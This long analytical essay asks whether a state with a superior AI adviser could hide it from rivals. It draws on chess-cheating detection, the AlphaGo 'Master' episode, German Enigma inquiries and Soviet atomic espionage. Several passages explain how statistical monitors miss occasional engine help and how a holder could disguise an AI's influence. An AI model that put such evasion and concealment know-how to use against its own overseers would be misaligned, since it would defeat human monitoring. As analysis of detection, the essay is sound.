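Without such an arrangement, a holder has to weigh the alarm an announcement would certainly cause against the alarm discovery might cause. A rival that uncovers a hidden adviser will wonder what else the holder is hiding, and the discovery may come during a crisis. Suppose discovery would alarm the rival twice as much as an announcement. Secrecy then causes less alarm on average only if the chance of discovery is below one half. If the risk is 20 per cent each year, the chance of discovery passes one half in the fourth year. A holder that expects its lead to last only a year or two might sensibly take that risk, but one that expects to stay ahead for a decade has a much stronger reason to tell its rivals first.

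## Whether a rival could tell good advice from luck

Without a spy or defector, a rival can discover a hidden adviser only by noticing that the holder's decisions have improved. Those who favor using the adviser sparingly assume that a few striking successes could be enough to reveal it, while those who favor using it at once assume that one piece of good advice seldom stands out. Who is closer to the truth depends mostly on how many decisions the rival can see and how well it can judge each one.

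### How many decisions it takes

Suppose a rival scores each of the holder's decisions as a success or a failure, and knows that a government with ordinary advisers succeeds half the time. It wants a test that gives a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time and detects a real improvement 80 per cent of the time. If the adviser raises the success rate to *p*, the number of independent decisions the rival must see is about

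*n* = [(1.645 × √0.25 + 0.842 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 5 and 80 per cent. A rival that watches twenty states with this test can expect one false alarm even if none of them has an adviser, so the last column of the table gives the numbers for a stricter test.

| Success rate with the adviser | Decisions needed, 5% false alarms | Decisions needed, 0.1% false alarms |
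|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,543 |
| 60% | 153 | 384 |
| 70% | 37 | 94 |
| 80% | 15 | 40 |

Few of a government's decisions are both important and visible to a particular rival. If there were five a year, the rival would need about 31 years to detect a rise in the success rate to 60 per cent, and three years to detect a rise to 80 per cent. The 17-month lead in the earlier example of a short-lived secret would cover only seven decisions. A rival that suspected an AI when at least six of the seven succeeded would detect a holder with an 80 per cent success rate 58 per cent of the time, and one with a 60 per cent rate 16 per cent of the time.

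These numbers support using the adviser freely on major decisions, but using it for everything is riskier because each small matter it settles gives the rival more data. If a trade ministry settled 150 customs disputes a year with the adviser's help, a rival that kept count could detect even a rise to 60 per cent in the ministry's success rate after about a year.

The neighbour in the opening example has lost only three negotiations. Between evenly matched states, luck would produce that run one time in eight, while a holder that won 80 per cent of its negotiations would produce it about half the time. If the neighbour had put the chance of facing such a holder at 1 per cent, it should now put it at 4 per cent.

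But the neighbour also knows the worst terms it would have accepted, and all three settlements came close to them. If settlements were normally equally likely to fall anywhere in the bargaining range, all three would land in the tenth nearest the neighbour's limit only one time in a thousand. So a holder that takes nearly everything available could stand out very quickly to the state it negotiates with, although outsiders who didn't know that state's limits would see three ordinary agreements. The neighbour may also act before it has strong evidence, as the opponent in Wang's model does once its suspicion passes a threshold.

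### Why governments are harder to score

The calculation assumes that the rival knows the holder's normal success rate, which is a large advantage. If the rival had to estimate that rate from the holder's earlier record, it would need about 305 decisions from before the holder began using the adviser and another 305 from afterwards to detect a rise from 50 to 60 per cent. For a rise to 80 per cent, it would need about 30 from each period. It would also have to guess when the holder began using the adviser and rule out other reasons for the improvement, such as a new foreign minister or a rise in the price of gas.

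Outcomes may also be linked. In *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (2022), Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who designs tests for cheating at chess, illustrates the problem with floods. If a hundred houses in different places all flood, coincidence is extremely unlikely, but if the houses stand together, one storm can explain all the floods. Regan treats moves in a game as only weakly linked, and lowers the test scores by 10 to 15 per cent to allow for this.

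Links between a government's results could be much stronger, because one energy shortage might weaken the neighbour's position on gas, fishing and debt together. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* decisions carry only as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 15 decisions are worth about three. Even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 3.3, so the rival could never collect enough of them to detect the adviser reliably. The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration, but it shows why a longer record may not help.

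Many results also take years to arrive. A gas contract that looks generous at signing may look foolish after prices fall, and nobody can judge an alliance until somebody tests it. If results take four years on average, a holder with a 17-month lead will have lost that lead before the rival can judge much of the holder's record.

### Grading every move

An observer can judge a chess player's moves without waiting for results, because chess engines are far stronger than any human and can find the best move in almost any position. Each game provides dozens of decisions to grade. Cheaters get an engine's advice during play, for example from a hidden phone, and investigators look for players whose moves match an engine's too often.

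Regan (2025), in *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, compares matching a chess engine's first choice to getting heads in a series of 100 coin tosses. A player rated about 2100, well above the average club player, should match about 50 moves in 100. The expected number ranges only from 39 for a player rated 1400 to 61 for one rated 2800, among the best in the world.

Some positions have an obvious best move that anyone would find. Regan's full test therefore estimates, for each position *i*, the probability *r*ᵢ that an honest player of a given skill would choose the engine's move. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, give the resulting score as

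*z* = (observed matches − Σ *r*ᵢ) / √(Σ *r*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ)).

If *r*ᵢ were 0.5 for all 100 moves, 60 matches would give a *z* of 2, which an honest player reaches about one time in 44. Seventy matches would give a *z* of 4, which an honest player reaches about one time in 31,600. For a first screening, Regan prefers 100 moves, which usually takes four games, and an observer would learn almost nothing from the results of four games alone.

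Even a *z* of 4 does not prove that a player cheated. Regan estimates that about one player in 5,000 to 10,000 cheats in face-to-face chess, compared with one in 50 to 100 online. Using the lower rate in each range, the odds that a player with this score cheated are about 3 to 1 in person and 300 to 1 online. Regan wants a *z* of at least 5 before relying on statistics alone in a face-to-face case, but accepts 2.5 as strong support for other evidence, such as a phone in the player's pocket.

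In the same way, a rival's conclusion about a government should depend on what the rival already suspected. Suppose the simple test with 5 per cent false alarms gives a positive result. A rival that had put the chance of a superior adviser at 1 per cent should raise it to only 14 per cent, while one that started at 50 per cent should raise it to 94 per cent. As rivals come to expect governments to have powerful advisers, they will need less evidence to believe that a particular government has one.

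Selecting the evidence after the event can make luck look suspicious. In November 2023, after the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura scored 45.5 points out of 46 in online blitz games, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik suggested that the streak was too improbable to be honest. Turk and Polson recount that Chess.com had generated nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games without finding any cheating, and that a separate statistical analysis put the probability that he was innocent at about 99.6 per cent. A very strong player who plays thousands of games will sometimes have such a streak. A foreign ministry that searches its files only after three defeats may likewise mistake a rival's luck for good advice.

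### Why occasional help is hard to catch

Tests for chess cheating work much less well against a player who seldom uses an engine. Turk and Polson simulated cheats who used an engine just after the hardest positions, and tried to catch them with their own monitor, which follows the order of a player's moves. Over 40 games, the monitor had almost no chance of catching a cheat who took help on five or fewer of the 40 moves in each game. It caught 79 per cent of those who took help on 12 moves and all who took it on 20.

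A cheat may need fewer than five moves. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, set two copies of a chess engine to play like ordinary club players and let a full-strength engine choose a few moves for White. Without help, White averaged about 0.51 points a game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. One well-timed engine move raised this to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. Five engine moves at random times raised it only to 0.585, so most of the benefit came from knowing when to intervene.

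By analogy, a holder could gain a lot by consulting its adviser only at turning points, if it could recognise them. In Keren's experiment, the strong engine analysed the whole game and determined when to step in. But a leader who consults an adviser only when a problem feels important may miss the moments when advice would help most.

Using advice sparingly hides the moves better than it hides the results. By the formula used earlier, an observer who knew that the players were equally matched could detect a rise from 0.51 to 0.82 in about 15 games without looking at the moves. But the observer would learn only that the player was better than expected, which is also true of a talented young player whose rating is out of date. Regan spent much of the pandemic estimating how much young players had improved while their official ratings were frozen.

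Help at difficult moments can also leave a pattern. Honest players usually make more mistakes as positions become harder, while a cheat who uses an engine only in hard positions may play unusually well in them. Turk and Polson rearranged the moves of simulated honest games so that the best ones fell in the hardest positions. This left the overall match rate and Regan's *z* unchanged, but the monitor caught 61 per cent of these simulated cheats over 40 games. A government that handled every crisis far better than it handled routine diplomacy might look odd for the same reason, although crises are too rare for a rival to be sure.

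These tests are weak at detecting light use, so a normal score proves little. In 2022, organisers of a tournament in St. Louis asked Regan to examine the recent play of Hans Niemann, whom the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, suspected of cheating. Time reported that Regan found Niemann's play within the expected range for his rating but did not exonerate him.

### The account called Master

The opposite extreme is an AI that plays every move and wins every game. On 29 December 2016 an anonymous account appeared on Tygem, a server for the board game Go. It was soon playing as "Master", and it beat many of the world's best professionals, playing about ten fast games a day. It then moved to another server, FoxGo. It won 60 games in all, and its only other game ended when the opponent's connection failed.

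Players suspected a machine within days. After the unidentified player had won 20 games in a row, the professional Ali Jabarin wrote that it was "definitely some strong computer", in a post that users copied into the forum thread *Who's playing in Tygem?*. Jabarin didn't know whether it was AlphaGo, the program from Google's AI company DeepMind that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol that March. A player evenly matched with their opponents would win 20 games in a row about once in a million attempts, and these opponents were among the best human players.

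Identifying the program took more guesswork. In the same thread, the user pookpooi listed several other strong programs and pointed to a crown symbol beside Master's name as a possible link to AlphaGo. Another user noted that software developers call a finished version a "gold master". *Is AlphaGo the Master?* (Dou, 2017) reports that by 4 January 2017 nearly everyone agreed that Master was an AI, but they were still arguing about whether it was AlphaGo. Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players* mentions suspicions that a Chinese or South Korean team had built it. Later that day, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, confirmed that Master was a new AlphaGo prototype. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017) records that the company had wanted to check that it was working well.

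Master tells us little about what a cautious holder could hide, because it didn't try to lose or even to play less often. It also played a game with quick results, against opponents whose strength everyone knew. But the episode shows how much it matters that observers already know such an AI can exist, because AlphaGo's victory over Lee had given them an obvious explanation for a player who never lost.

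### Whether a rival's AI could grade a government

A rival with its own AI might try to judge the holder's decisions directly, as an engine judges chess moves. The best large-scale example comes from Go. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used the superhuman program KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. KataGo simulated 10,000 game patterns for each decision, and the researchers compared the human move's chance of winning with that of the program's choice. The quality of play had changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

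The players' moves also improved when they differed from KataGo's first choice, so the players had done more than memorise the program's answers. Counting only exact matches would have missed part of this improvement. A rival might similarly miss an adviser's influence if it checked only whether the holder did what the rival's AI would have recommended.

Grading a foreign government's decisions would be much harder. KataGo had access to the whole board and the rules, whereas a rival seldom knows what options the holder had, what its intelligence services had reported, or what its leaders wanted. An AI could simulate a gas negotiation 10,000 times, but no one could be confident that the simulated ministers behaved like real ones. Regan also trained the chess model on a decade of games between players of known strength, and there is no comparable archive of diplomats facing similar problems.

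The rival's AI would also be weaker than the holder's, by definition. Chess tests work because the engine is stronger than the player, but a weaker judge may mark a brilliant decision as a mistake. Gu Li, one of the professionals who lost to Master, wrote that AlphaGo had "completely subverted the control and judgment of us Go players", according to Fortune (2017). A rival that saw a series of strange choices might conclude that the holder's leaders were incompetent, at least until the results came in.

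This protection may not last. A rival that later obtained a better AI could use its records to regrade old negotiations, just as KataGo graded games from 1950. By then the holder would probably have lost its lead, but the discovery could still damage relations. Some government decisions would be easier to grade than diplomacy. A rival could compare a central bank's currency trades or a state company's auction bids with market prices, often within days.

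### The War College classroom

A 2024 trial at the US Army War College seems at first to show that people quickly notice when an adviser is using AI. William Barry, a professor at the college, took part in a seminar with an AI "strategic advisor" that had studied the readings for the seminar's first eleven lessons. In the first lesson, Barry kept the AI behind a laptop screen, consulted it quietly and answered questions when called on. Some students called the help "unfair", and in the third lesson, after several more answers, the class demanded to see the AI. Barry then displayed it on a monitor for the remaining 27 hours of class.

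The students almost certainly knew that Barry was using an AI, since they would hardly have called the help unfair or asked to see the adviser otherwise. Army War College (2024), an account by Barry and Lieutenant Colonel Blair Wilcox, describes conversations with the AI during class but does not record what the students heard beforehand. Barry was also known for this kind of work. *Army War College professor incorporates AI into teaching strategic leaders*, by Goulette, describes his teaching with an AI robot called Maria-Bot. The trial therefore shows that visible help impressed a class, but not that a class could deduce hidden help from good answers.

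It is also weak evidence about how good the advice was. Barry and Wilcox were promoting the system, and they report no comparison with an unassisted participant. According to *Hybrid Intelligence*, from the army podcast The Convergence, Barry was a civilian with no military experience, and both Barry and the AI had limitations during the course. Barry's good answers about military planning may have stood out more because the students didn't expect them.

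### If better decisions matter less than expected

A rival can notice better decisions only if they produce better results. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper published by Perry World House, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) argues that better decisions would improve results in war less than many people expect. The argument covers more than advice, because artificial general intelligence could also direct forces at great speed.

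In war, each side learns to be unpredictable. In the simplest version of this contest, one player hides a coin in one hand and the other guesses which. If the first player chooses at random, a perfect strategist will still guess wrong half the time. Weisiger concludes that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of such contests, and that a real one might have blind spots for an enemy to exploit.

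Weisiger's main example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, but if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. A superior adviser might have identified the best available gamble, but it could still have failed. Observers could not have judged from the German victory alone how good the decision had been.

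Good decisions can fail to bring good results for other reasons too. The route with the fewest losses through a well-prepared defence still involves heavy losses, and when one side gains from a new weapon, the other soon finds ways to limit it, as both sides have done with drones in Ukraine. Even military victory may not bring the political result a state wanted, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq. An observer who judged those wars by their final outcomes would have missed any good advice that commanders received.

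Keren's chess experiment is a reason not to take the argument too far, since one or two better moves were enough to transform the results. Advice would probably do less in war than in chess, which has no hidden moves or bad weather. Negotiation may fall between the two. A negotiator can sometimes win better terms by working out what the other side values, and the other side can't prevent this just by being unpredictable.

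Halving the adviser's effect roughly quadruples the number of decisions a rival needs to detect it. If the holder succeeded 80 per cent of the time, the rival could probably detect the change by the fifteenth decision, when the holder would have gained about 4.5 extra successes. If the holder succeeded 60 per cent of the time, detection would probably take 153 decisions, and the holder would have gained about 15 extra successes by then. At five decisions a year, 153 decisions would take three decades. During a 17-month lead, however, the weaker adviser would add less than one success, compared with about two for the stronger. If Weisiger is right, a military adviser might stay hidden mainly because it changed so little, and its holder would have less reason to protect it.

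## What a suspicious rival concludes and does

A rival that has ruled out luck still has to work out what beat it, and its response will depend on the answer. The best record of a government facing this question is the series of German inquiries into whether the Allies were reading Enigma. The analogy is imperfect because the Germans were looking for a leak in their own messages, and an advisory AI doesn't need one. But the Germans had much more evidence than three bad settlements, and they still wrongly concluded that the Allies weren't reading Enigma.

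### The rendezvous at Tarrafal Bay

In September 1941 Bletchley decrypted messages arranging for three U-boats to meet in Tarrafal Bay, a remote anchorage in the Cape Verde islands. One was going home and had spare torpedoes for the second, and the second's doctor was to treat a sick man on the third. The Admiralty sent a submarine, HMS *Clyde*, to sink them. *Clyde* arrived on the night of 27 September, fired six torpedoes at one U-boat and missed, and collided with another. All three U-boats got away.

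The British had taken a serious risk and gained almost nothing. The U-boat command, under Admiral Karl Dönitz, thought a British submarine was unlikely to have come to that bay on that night by chance. On 1 October it ordered temporary changes to the cipher, which kept Bletchley from reading its messages for seven days. Vice Admiral Erhard Maertens, the navy's chief of communications, then investigated. His 18-page report found nothing wrong with Enigma and suggested that neutral ships had reported the U-boats, or that the British had found them by direction-finding (taking bearings on a radio transmission from several places). *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (Mulligan, 1985) examines this review.

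### What the investigators blamed

Dönitz became suspicious again in early 1943. For two and a half weeks in January, his U-boats found no convoys on the North Atlantic routes to Britain, according to an account on the military history site Weapons and Warfare. German codebreakers were also reading Allied estimates of where the U-boats were, and some were uncomfortably accurate. In April, the Allies estimated that twenty boats were in an area that held eighteen.

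Maertens investigated again and found other explanations. The Allied reports credited direction-finding. Papers from a French Resistance radio station showed that agents were reporting U-boat departures. Some Allied estimates were also vague, and Maertens argued that codebreaking would have made them exact.

That last argument was a mistake, because the Allies' codebreaking was often late or incomplete. Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles (1977), in *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic*, explain that from November 1941 the Germans disguised map positions within their enciphered messages, and that the Allies sometimes needed days to tell which of several possible positions was correct. A rival looking for an AI adviser could make the same mistake by treating a few poor decisions as proof that the holder has no such adviser, when the holder's leaders had ignored its advice.

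The Germans also had a new explanation for their losses. On 2 February 1943 they recovered an advanced radar from a British bomber that had come down at Rotterdam. U-boats' warning receivers couldn't detect it, and British aircraft were already using it against them in the Bay of Biscay. Dönitz decided that, apart from "two or three doubtful cases", the enemy was getting its information mainly from airborne radar. But he remained uneasy, and in late April he noted that the Allies suspected U-boats were in an area where none had used a radio for several days, so direction-finding couldn't have located them.

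In August the German navy received an accurate warning through German intelligence in Switzerland. *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States Department of the Navy* (2014) reproduces the message, which said that the Allies had been deciphering orders to U-boats for several months and named as its source a Swiss-American secretary in a high position in the US Navy Department. The German navy's security department replied that continuous reading of its messages was out of the question. It accepted only that the Allies might have taken cipher papers from a sinking U-boat.

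The navy therefore ordered a remedy for stolen papers. Every holder of an Enigma machine had a sealed envelope containing a keyword, and altered the daily settings by amounts that the letters of the keyword gave. This made a captured list of settings harder to use, but Bletchley was working out the settings afresh each day and could work out the altered ones in the same way.

German staff also reviewed the U-boats' meetings at sea and found that for part of that August Allied forces had turned up at every one. In *Der Fall WICHER*, a formerly secret study released by the US National Security Agency, Meyer writes that the naval high command left the matter unresolved and preferred to blame radar and treason. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007) notes that Germany's wartime code makers did not accept that the Allies had broken Enigma until the British government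 announced it in 1974.

### Why they kept clearing Enigma

Enigma had so many trillions of possible settings that the Germans thought nobody could find the right one in time to use it. Ratcliff (2003) identifies this error in *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure*. The number of settings measured security only against an enemy who tried them one by one, and German experts had no idea that the Allies had invented machines to avoid doing so.

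After conquering Poland in 1939, the German army found decrypted German messages there, which showed that the Poles had been reading Enigma before the war. Its experts decided that a general attack on the cipher would have needed either a special machine or a huge punched-card operation, and they doubted that the Poles had managed anything so large. Captured officers confirmed the story later in the war, but they were too senior to know the young Polish mathematicians' methods, so, as Meyer notes, the Germans were not shown how it was done.

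The clues were also scattered. According to Meyer, the navy apparently never learned of the Polish case, and the armed forces' cipher experts never learned of the warning from Washington, because Hitler had ordered that secrets be shared only with those who needed them. Nobody had evidence both that Enigma could be broken and that someone was breaking it. A government today could ask an AI to search all its ministries' files for a common explanation, but only if the ministries agreed to share them.

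*Search for Security*, an earlier study by Ratcliff, blames the investigators' flawed methods and their refusal to take fairly obvious signs seriously. It also describes an assumption that may matter more for AI. The investigators readily believed that the Allies were ahead in radar and other ways of locating ships, which they already knew the Allies had, but not that they were ahead in codebreaking.

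Meyer doubts that the Germans were as confident in Enigma as they claimed after the war. From 1943 they behaved as if they knew that a large Allied organisation was attacking it, though they suspected that traitors were supplying the settings. They restricted what users could send by Enigma, spread the traffic over more and more keys and investigated people with access to the keys. Meyer concludes that the affair doesn't support the usual rule of Allied security, that a codebreaking success will end if the enemy learns anything about it, because the Allies kept reading Enigma even though the Germans learned a good deal. But Meyer also thinks the Allies' success was precarious, and that a few more interrogations might have ended it.

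### How others found out

John Cairncross, a Soviet agent at Bletchley, passed the decrypts to Moscow, so the Soviet Union learned that Britain was reading Enigma without having to infer it from how the British fought. British precautions at sea could not have prevented this.

One good wartime example of someone deducing a secret source from an enemy's actions comes from March 1943. Lieutenant McMahan, a US Navy codebreaker, read a German message in which Dönitz cancelled an order only a few hours old and sent the U-boats on a very different course. McMahan thought Dönitz must have read an Allied message diverting a convoy. The office that routed convoys was reluctant to show its messages to a codebreaker, but McMahan persuaded it to, and he found the one that had ordered the diversion.

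McMahan had advantages that few rivals would have. He could read Dönitz's orders, so he knew exactly what Dönitz had changed and when, and could look for the one secret that would explain it. Allied decrypts had also already shown, in December 1942, that the Germans were reading the convoy cipher. The Allies still took months to act. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence* dates the demonstration of the compromise to May 1943 and the cipher's replacement to 10 June.

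An advisory AI would seldom leave such a precise trail. If the holder changed its position in the gas talks overnight, the neighbour could check whether a spy had leaked something the neighbour wrote the day before. It would find no leak, because the AI had only reconsidered what everyone already knew. But if the neighbour was reading the holder's diplomatic cables, it might see instructions that no diplomat there would have written, which would be much better evidence than any settlement.

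### When AI is the first guess

In the 1940s, the true explanation seemed far-fetched compared with the false ones. But a rival today has heard about AI for years and may think of it first. How much this matters depends on how well the rival can use the results to distinguish between explanations.

The neighbour settled close to its limit in all three defeats. Suppose it considers four explanations: luck, an informer, a broken cipher and a superior AI. As calculated earlier, luck would produce three settlements that close about one time in a thousand. Suppose each of the other explanations would produce them half the time. The table shows how two neighbours with different initial expectations should revise their beliefs.

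| Explanation | Seldom thinks of AI: before | After | Expects AI: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck or ordinary skill | 60% | under 1% | 40% | under 1% |
| An informer | 25% | 62% | 15% | 25% |
| A broken cipher | 10% | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| A superior AI | 5% | 12% | 40% | 67% |

Both neighbours reject luck as the explanation. But the first still thinks an informer is five times as likely as an AI, as it did at the start, because either would explain the defeats equally well. A rival can conclude from bad results that something is wrong without being able to tell what. Its explanation then depends mostly on what it already believed, and a government that believes in AI will probably blame AI.

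The neighbour could learn more by putting a false minimum price in the ministry's files and telling only two people the true one. If the holder's next offer is close to the false price, someone is leaking or intercepting documents. If it is close to the true price, the holder may be working the price out. The Germans could have tested Enigma in a similar way, by using it to announce a false rendezvous and watching whether the Allies came.

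Nobody seems to have measured how readily governments suspect AI, but some people suspect it on little evidence. Members of Congress asked whether a chatbot had influenced the raid on Venezuela, though nothing about the raid pointed to one. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, thought it quite possible that the Chinese "have things privately that are really, really good". A rival that thinks this way may suspect that the holder has a superior adviser before the holder has won anything.

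The rival may also suspect states that don't have a strategic AI. A country with a gifted foreign minister and a run of luck could become a target for spies looking for an AI that doesn't exist. That would help a state that does have one a little, because a rival that suspects ten governments has to divide its attention among them.

A rival that correctly guesses its opponent is using AI may still underestimate how good that AI is. The radar from Rotterdam did sink U-boats, which made it easier to stop looking for another explanation. Commercial AI models could have the same effect today. A ministry that knows its opponents use these models might credit their success to skilled use and never ask whether they have something better, in which case the holder would have lost very little.

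### Moscow after Hiroshima, Beijing after AlphaGo

Correct attribution harms the holder only if the rival does something it wouldn't have done anyway. The Soviet atomic programme is the usual example of a state speeding up after a rival's success. In 1941 Soviet spies obtained a British report on the feasibility of a uranium bomb. The next spring the physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that the work had become secret. Stalin approved a small research programme that September.

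Stalin made the atomic bomb a priority only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later he set up a special committee under Lavrenti Beria, his security chief, with first call on the country's resources, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Four years of good intelligence about the secret American project had led to only a modest effort to match it, much smaller than the one that followed the demonstration at Hiroshima. The end of the war partly explains the difference, because in 1942 the Soviet Union was fighting for survival and had little to spare.

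Hiroshima greatly increased Soviet efforts to build an atomic bomb, but Soviet spies had already been stealing what they could. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, the two most important Soviet agents among the Manhattan Project's physicists, were both passing on information before the bombing.

China's response to AlphaGo is closer in subject, though the stakes were much lower. The program beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, in May 2017. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, reported in 2017 that the military's strategists had studied AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol and thought it showed what AI could do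 for command decisions.

The timing makes the case look stronger than it is. A Chinese industrial policy published in 2015 already included AI among its priorities, and a national plan takes longer than two months to write. AlphaGo probably made the work already under way more ambitious and helped its supporters win arguments for funding.

A quiet adviser would be much less alarming than either event, because the whole world knew who had bombed Hiroshima and Google had advertised AlphaGo's matches. Anyone in the neighbour's government who wanted an emergency programme would first have to persuade sceptical colleagues that a fishing boundary proved the existence of a superior AI. Their position would be closer to Moscow's between 1941 and 1945, when Soviet leaders had reports of a secret weapon but hadn't seen it work.

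### Rivals that are already trying

Rivals may also have little room to speed up. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of copying its Claude models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Axios reports that the companies allegedly used thousands of accounts to hold millions of exchanges with Claude. They had good commercial reasons to copy the best models, whether or not they suspected a secret adviser.

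Fear can't add much to the efforts of a company or government that is already copying its competitors and building as fast as its chip supply allows. Suspicion can lead a finance ministry to spend more, but advanced chips and experienced researchers take time to produce. Suspicion would matter more where the obstacle was doubt or indifference, as it partly was in Moscow before 1945.

That is a good argument about the amount of effort, but suspicion can also change where the effort goes. Distillation works only on a model that outsiders can query. If the holder's adviser runs on a closed government network, a rival gets no closer to it by copying Claude. The rival first has to learn that the adviser exists, and then find out who runs it and where. An intelligence service with a hundred officers, ten of them working on AI, could triple that part of its work without increasing its total effort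 by moving another twenty from other duties.

### More effort and better aim

Learning which approaches to try can help a rival build its own adviser at least as much as a larger budget. Suppose there are eight plausible approaches and only one works. Each takes six months to test, and the rival can afford to test two at a time. It will need between one and four rounds of testing, which take 15 months on average. If fear of the holder leads it to double its budget, the average falls to nine months. If it instead learns that four of the eight approaches don't work, the average also falls to nine months, at no extra cost. If it learns that the working approach is one of a particular two, it needs only six months.

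The holder's diplomacy would give a rival very little information of this kind. It might show that at least one of the eight approaches works, but not which one.

Soviet scientists received both kinds of help. The bombing of Hiroshima justified the expense. Within a week, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project that Soviet engineers used as a guide to the problems they had to solve. Spies supplied about 10,000 pages of technical material, including the design of the plutonium bomb. Two agents sent that design independently, which helped convince the Soviets that it wasn't a trap.

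The historian David Holloway's work suggests that espionage saved the Soviet Union two to three years in building an atomic bomb. The historian Michael Gordin questions whether it saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received. He agrees that it spared them much uncertainty. A rival that stole a copy of an AI adviser could run it without repeating the research, but would still have reason to test it carefully before trusting an enemy's system with its own strategy.

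Anthropic seems to have had the same distinction in mind in November 2026. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

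So competitors could read METR's conclusions, which might encourage them to work harder, but not most of the evidence behind them, from which they might have learned what to work on. Anthropic evidently thought the evidence was more dangerous to release, or at least more worth protecting. That doesn't prove it was more dangerous, since companies have other reasons to keep their methods private, and nobody outside can check how much the missing evidence would have helped a rival. METR also reported that much of it was open to more than one interpretation, so a rival might not have known what to do with it.

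The redactions were informative because METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made them and whether they mattered to its findings. Some were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day under similar terms, called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research in July. An attentive competitor could tell that AI might be speeding up Anthropic's work and that the company had something worth hiding, which is about as much as Flyorov had learned from what the physics journals stopped publishing.

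If a holder acts on good advice but reveals nothing about its AI, a rival is therefore more likely to increase its effort than to improve its methods. Theft is a more serious risk, because a spy service with even a vague suspicion knows which people to approach.

### Cheaper responses

A suspicious rival may try to become harder to predict rather than steal the AI or build its own. Matching a superior adviser could take years, and sabotage could start a war. Becoming less predictable would be much easier, and the rival could do it without first working out what had beaten it.

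The Germans protected their communications fairly well even though they had misunderstood the problem. They sent messages by landline wherever they could. For the Ardennes offensive of December 1944, they kept radio silence and sent the operational orders by courier, so Bletchley had little to decrypt. Late in the war, the navy gave individual U-boats their own cipher keys so that one captured or betrayed key would expose only one boat. This also made the keys much harder to break by calculation. According to the Weapons and Warfare account, Bletchley solved only three of them, and those only briefly. By analogy, a neighbour that blames a spy and stops writing down its minimum terms also gives an AI less to work with.

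A rival can also limit its losses by acting less predictably. Suppose the neighbour has one patrol boat to guard two fishing grounds, where a night's illegal catch is worth 3 and 1. Its captain guards the richer ground three nights in four, but follows habits that the holder's AI has learned to predict. The holder's fishing boats always go to the unguarded ground, so they take 1 on three nights and 3 on the fourth, an average of 1.5. If the captain instead chooses at random each night, with the same odds, the boats average 0.75 whichever ground they choose. This halves the neighbour's losses without it having to buy an AI or find out whether the holder has one.

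Randomising decisions works less well where others value a state for being predictable. A state that drew lots to decide whether to honour a gas contract would soon have trouble finding customers. Precautions also cause problems at home. A ministry that trusts only two people with its minimum terms will negotiate slowly, and one that hunts for an informer who doesn't exist may drive out its best staff.

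These responses make the holder's choice less all-or-nothing than the loss of a broken cipher would suggest. They can reduce the holder's gains from the adviser long before anyone identifies it. After Tarrafal Bay, for example, temporary cipher changes set Bletchley back a week, even though Maertens later cleared Enigma.

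## How the source could be disguised, and at what cost

A rival can take precautions whatever it blames for its defeats, but it will search for a secret adviser only if it thinks there might be one. The AI's holder can make that less likely by crediting its successes to talented people or ordinary intelligence gathering, spreading the advice over many small decisions, delaying action until something else seems to explain it, or deliberately choosing worse options than the AI recommends.

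### Crediting people or spies

British commanders needed a spotter aircraft to explain how they had found a convoy, because nobody can work out a ship's position by reasoning alone. But a gifted negotiator could think of a good opening offer for a gas contract without an AI's help, so the AI's holder can credit its foreign minister instead of inventing a master spy like Boniface. The minister really did make the offer, and it contains nothing that only an AI could have known.

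This cover works best for one ministry. Suppose the neighbour thinks that one ministry in 20 has somebody good enough to match the holder's results, and that one state in 100 has a superior AI. If all the successes come from the foreign ministry, talent is five times as likely as an AI to be the explanation. If the trade ministry does equally well, the chance that both ministries have such a person is one in 400, so an AI is four times as likely as talent. With a third ministry, it is 80 times as likely. The calculation exaggerates the danger, because a well-run government may recruit good people everywhere. Still, a holder that relies on this cover would be wise to use its adviser in only a few fields. Retirements are also a risk, since a neighbour that meets the same skill in three successive ministers will look for something they have in common.

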